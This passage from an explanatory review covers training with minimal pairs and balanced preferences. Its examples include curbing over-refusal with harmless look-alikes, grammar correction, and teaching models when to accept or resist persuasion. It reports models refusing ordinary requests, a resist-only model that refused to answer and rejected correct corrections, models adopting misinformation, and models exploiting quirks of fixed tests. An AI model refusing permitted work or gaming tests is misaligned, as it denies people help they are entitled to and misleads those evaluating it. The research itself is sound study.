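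The twins had to closely resemble the harmful requests to work well. After fine-tuning with the original twins, the model refused 21% of a set of ordinary requests. When the researchers had GPT-4o reword the twins and drop one detail, the model refused 55%. With looser rewording it refused 60%, about the same as with the 22,000 general examples.

GPT-4o's choice of words could also give the model a new surface cue. If many twins contain reassurances such as "legally", the model might learn to trust any request that contains one, even if it comes from a thief. A developer can prevent this by adding harmful requests that contain the same reassurances.

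*Discern Truth from Falsehood* found a much smaller benefit from harmless look-alikes. Adding 250 of them from XSTest to the training data raised the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 66% to 74%. The model still refused about a quarter of the prompts in a set it had trained on. The look-alikes weren't paired with particular harmful requests, and the training data contained four refusals for each look-alike, so both their content and their number may have limited the effect.

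The paper explains the problem with a formula for how training on one prompt, x, changes the response to another, x′:

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ similarity of x and x′

Similarity here means how much the two prompts would push the model's parameters in the same direction. Similarity between harmful requests and their look-alikes was high, and ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed it. Each refusal the model learned therefore also made it more likely to refuse the look-alikes.

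The proposed remedy adds a stage before safety training that pushes the model's internal representations of 250 harmless look-alikes away from those of 500 harmful prompts, without teaching the model any responses. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that two models then answered on XSTest and on OR-Bench, a larger set of look-alikes that the researchers had not used in training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: XSTest | Qwen2.5-7B: OR-Bench | Llama 3 8B: XSTest | Llama 3 8B: OR-Bench |
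|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 66% | 34% | 79% | 59% |
| Look-alikes added to the training data | 74% | 53% | 84% | 59% |
| Representations separated first | 93% | 71% | 93% | 85% |

In all six cases, between 91% and 95% of the replies to harmful prompts were safe. The gain was smaller on CoCoNot, a 2024 collection by Brahman and colleagues, because the two models already answered 87% and 94% of its harmless prompts after ordinary safety training. Separating the representations beforehand raised these figures to 96% and 99%.

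This method contrasts two groups rather than matched pairs, and the groups came from different sources, so the model could have learned to separate them by style. But when the researchers tracked a smaller Qwen model on XSTest's own harmful prompts, it became more likely to refuse them but no more likely to refuse the harmless ones, so style can't be the whole explanation. The extra stage also made the two larger models' ordinary replies slightly worse, according to a judge model, which preferred them to replies from the versions with ordinary safety training only 46% of the time.

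### Penalising the unchanged sentence

Training grammar correctors on paired outputs can discourage both needless edits and missed errors. Cao, Yang and Ng (2021), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Contrastive Learning in Low Error Density Domains*, worked with website text, where only about a quarter of sentences contain errors. They first trained two correctors only on flawed sentences by learners of English, then fine-tuned them on 4,729 web sentences, 78% of which needed no correction.

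Their method adds a second term to the usual loss:

max(0, γ − [ln P(right correction) − ln P(wrong correction)])

The term is zero once the right correction is sufficiently more probable than the wrong one. One of the correctors uses a γ of 0.85, which requires the right correction to be at least 2.3 times as probable.

The wrong corrections come from two sources. Some are the model's own most probable outputs that don't match the target, which are needless edits when the sentence is clean. The researchers also add an unchanged copy of each flawed sentence. Copying is therefore the better response only when the sentence is clean.

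The table gives results on general web text for a corrector pre-trained on artificial errors and for one based on BART, a language model from Facebook.

| Training on web text | First corrector: precision | First corrector: recall | BART: precision | BART: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 23.0% | 26.4% | 17.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.1% | 16.6% | 41.4% | 12.5% |
| Contrast with the model's own mistakes | 36.5% | 20.5% | 42.0% | 15.8% |
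| Contrast with mistakes and unchanged copies | 37.2% | 23.2% | 43.7% | 16.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both correctors more precise, but each lost more than a quarter of its good edits. With the full method, the first corrector made as many good edits as it had before fine-tuning and less than half as many unwanted ones. BART lost only about one good edit per 100 corrections in the reference. Adding the unchanged copies raised precision and recall for both correctors, here and on a set of more professional writing. The correctors still missed more than three quarters of the errors. They are also far smaller than current models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to them.

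### Teaching a model when to change its mind

Paired outputs alone don't prevent a model from learning a shortcut. If the better response in every pair is to stand firm, the model can fit them all by never changing its answer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) compared this kind of training with a balanced version in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*.

They had two small models debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several replies from different instructions, such as to argue logically, appeal to emotion, agree or refuse to budge. This produced a tree of possible conversations, in which they scored every reply:

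score = 1 if the reply's answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all the replies to it

A reply therefore scored higher if it led to right answers later on. When two replies to the same message gave different answers, the higher-scoring one became the preferred response and the other the rejected one. The preferred reply accepted the correction if the model had been wrong, and usually resisted the other speaker if it had been right.

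Resistance was the better choice more often than acceptance, so the researchers discarded some resistance examples to balance the two kinds. Otherwise the model could have lowered its loss just by resisting more often. The accept-only version had the least data, so they limited the other two versions to the same number of examples. Differences in training set size therefore don't explain the results.

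The table shows the averages of three runs with Llama-3.1-70B. In the misinformation test, a persuader argues for false claims. The challenge is always "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The last two columns come from a test in which half of the messages argue against a right answer and half offer a correction to a wrong one.

| Training | Misinformation adopted | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge | Right answers kept | Right corrections accepted |
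|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The resist-only model was the best at resisting misinformation, but it accepted only 13.7% of the corrections that were right. Its accuracy was poor even before anyone challenged it, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across runs. In some runs it had learned to refuse to answer.

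The misinformation and challenge tests can't measure good judgment, because a model that never changed its answer would resist both perfectly. In the last two columns, such a model would score 100% and 0%, an average of 50%. The balanced model averaged 74.6%, the untrained model 58.0% and the resist-only model 32.2%. Balanced training raised the scores in both columns, which a shift in the threshold for changing an answer can't do.

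The smaller models improved mainly at keeping right answers. Llama-3.1-8B kept 61.7% of its right answers after balanced training, up from 27.1%, and accepted right corrections about as often as before. Mistral-7B kept 53.0%, up from 25.3%, but the share of right corrections it accepted fell from 65.6% to 59.2%.

Later work confirms the danger of training models only to resist. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to resist users' mistaken suggestions accepted only 27% to 47% of correct ones. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes a preference dataset that balances resisting with giving way and adds questions without any persuasion. Those questions might prevent the drop in initial accuracy seen in the resist-only model, because they reward a correct answer before any persuasion.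 *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) points out that most research still treats excessive agreement and stubbornness as separate problems.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined how a balanced model, Llama-3.1-8B, decides whether to switch answers. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict its decisions from six pieces of information. Only two mattered significantly: the probability Llama gave to its own answer and the probability it gave to the alternative. These two alone predicted 96% of its decisions. Neither how confident each speaker sounded nor whether the new answer was right made a significant difference. Llama seems to compare the two answers and choose the more plausible one. The researchers analysed only the trained model, so it isn't clear how much of this behaviour the training created.

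A model that relies on plausibility is vulnerable to plausible falsehoods. This may explain the results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After balanced training, Mistral-7B adopted misinformation on 55% of these questions, up from 31%, and Llama-3.1-8B on 45%, up from 33%. The larger Llama model's rate fell from 38% to 28%, perhaps because it had learned more of the facts.

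### When do opposite answers do harm?

Zhu and colleagues attributed over-refusal partly to "static conflict", in which "I don't know" training gives similar questions opposite labels. Minimal pairs create this conflict on purpose. Whether they help depends on whether the model can detect the difference that decides the answer and whether the labels are correct.

The two sentences about Alice differ in a visible verb. The questions about who wrote *Emma* and *Evelina* don't show which author the model knows. If its internal state doesn't show this either, more pairs like this can't teach it to choose better.

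The model sometimes has access to its own knowledge, though. The balanced Llama could use the probabilities of the two answers, which partly reflected that knowledge. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* suggests that a developer can also make a difference between cases easier for the model to use before training it to respond.

Models often seem to encode whether a request is harmful already. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Probes fitted before the fine-tuning still separated harmful from harmless requests in all of them, including models that complied with most harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* found that models' internal features separated harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes less reliably. The two findings are compatible because look-alikes are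 harder to classify.

A developer can check this before paying for thousands of pairs by fitting a probe on some pairs and testing it on others. If the probe does no better than chance at telling which member of a new pair needs action, the pairs are unlikely to teach the model the difference. A successful probe is encouraging but not conclusive, because it may be detecting traces of the editing process.

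Wrong labels are especially harmful in pairs because the two inputs are so close. If an annotator corrects "She have new car" to "She has new car" and the developer reuses the corrected sentence as an example that needs no changes, both examples teach the model to ignore the missing "a". Harmless twins carry a similar risk. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, GPT-4o wrote the twins and decided whether they were safe to answer, and the researchers acknowledge that it could miss subtle harmful intent. A model trained on such a twin would learn to help with a request it should refuse.

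Even strong models struggle to detect some differences. *RefusalBench*, by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, tested whether models decline to answer when given flawed documents. Leading models' refusal accuracy fell below 50% on tasks with several documents. Muhamed and colleagues also warn that models memorise fixed test questions and exploit quirks in them, so the researchers use a program to generate new cases.
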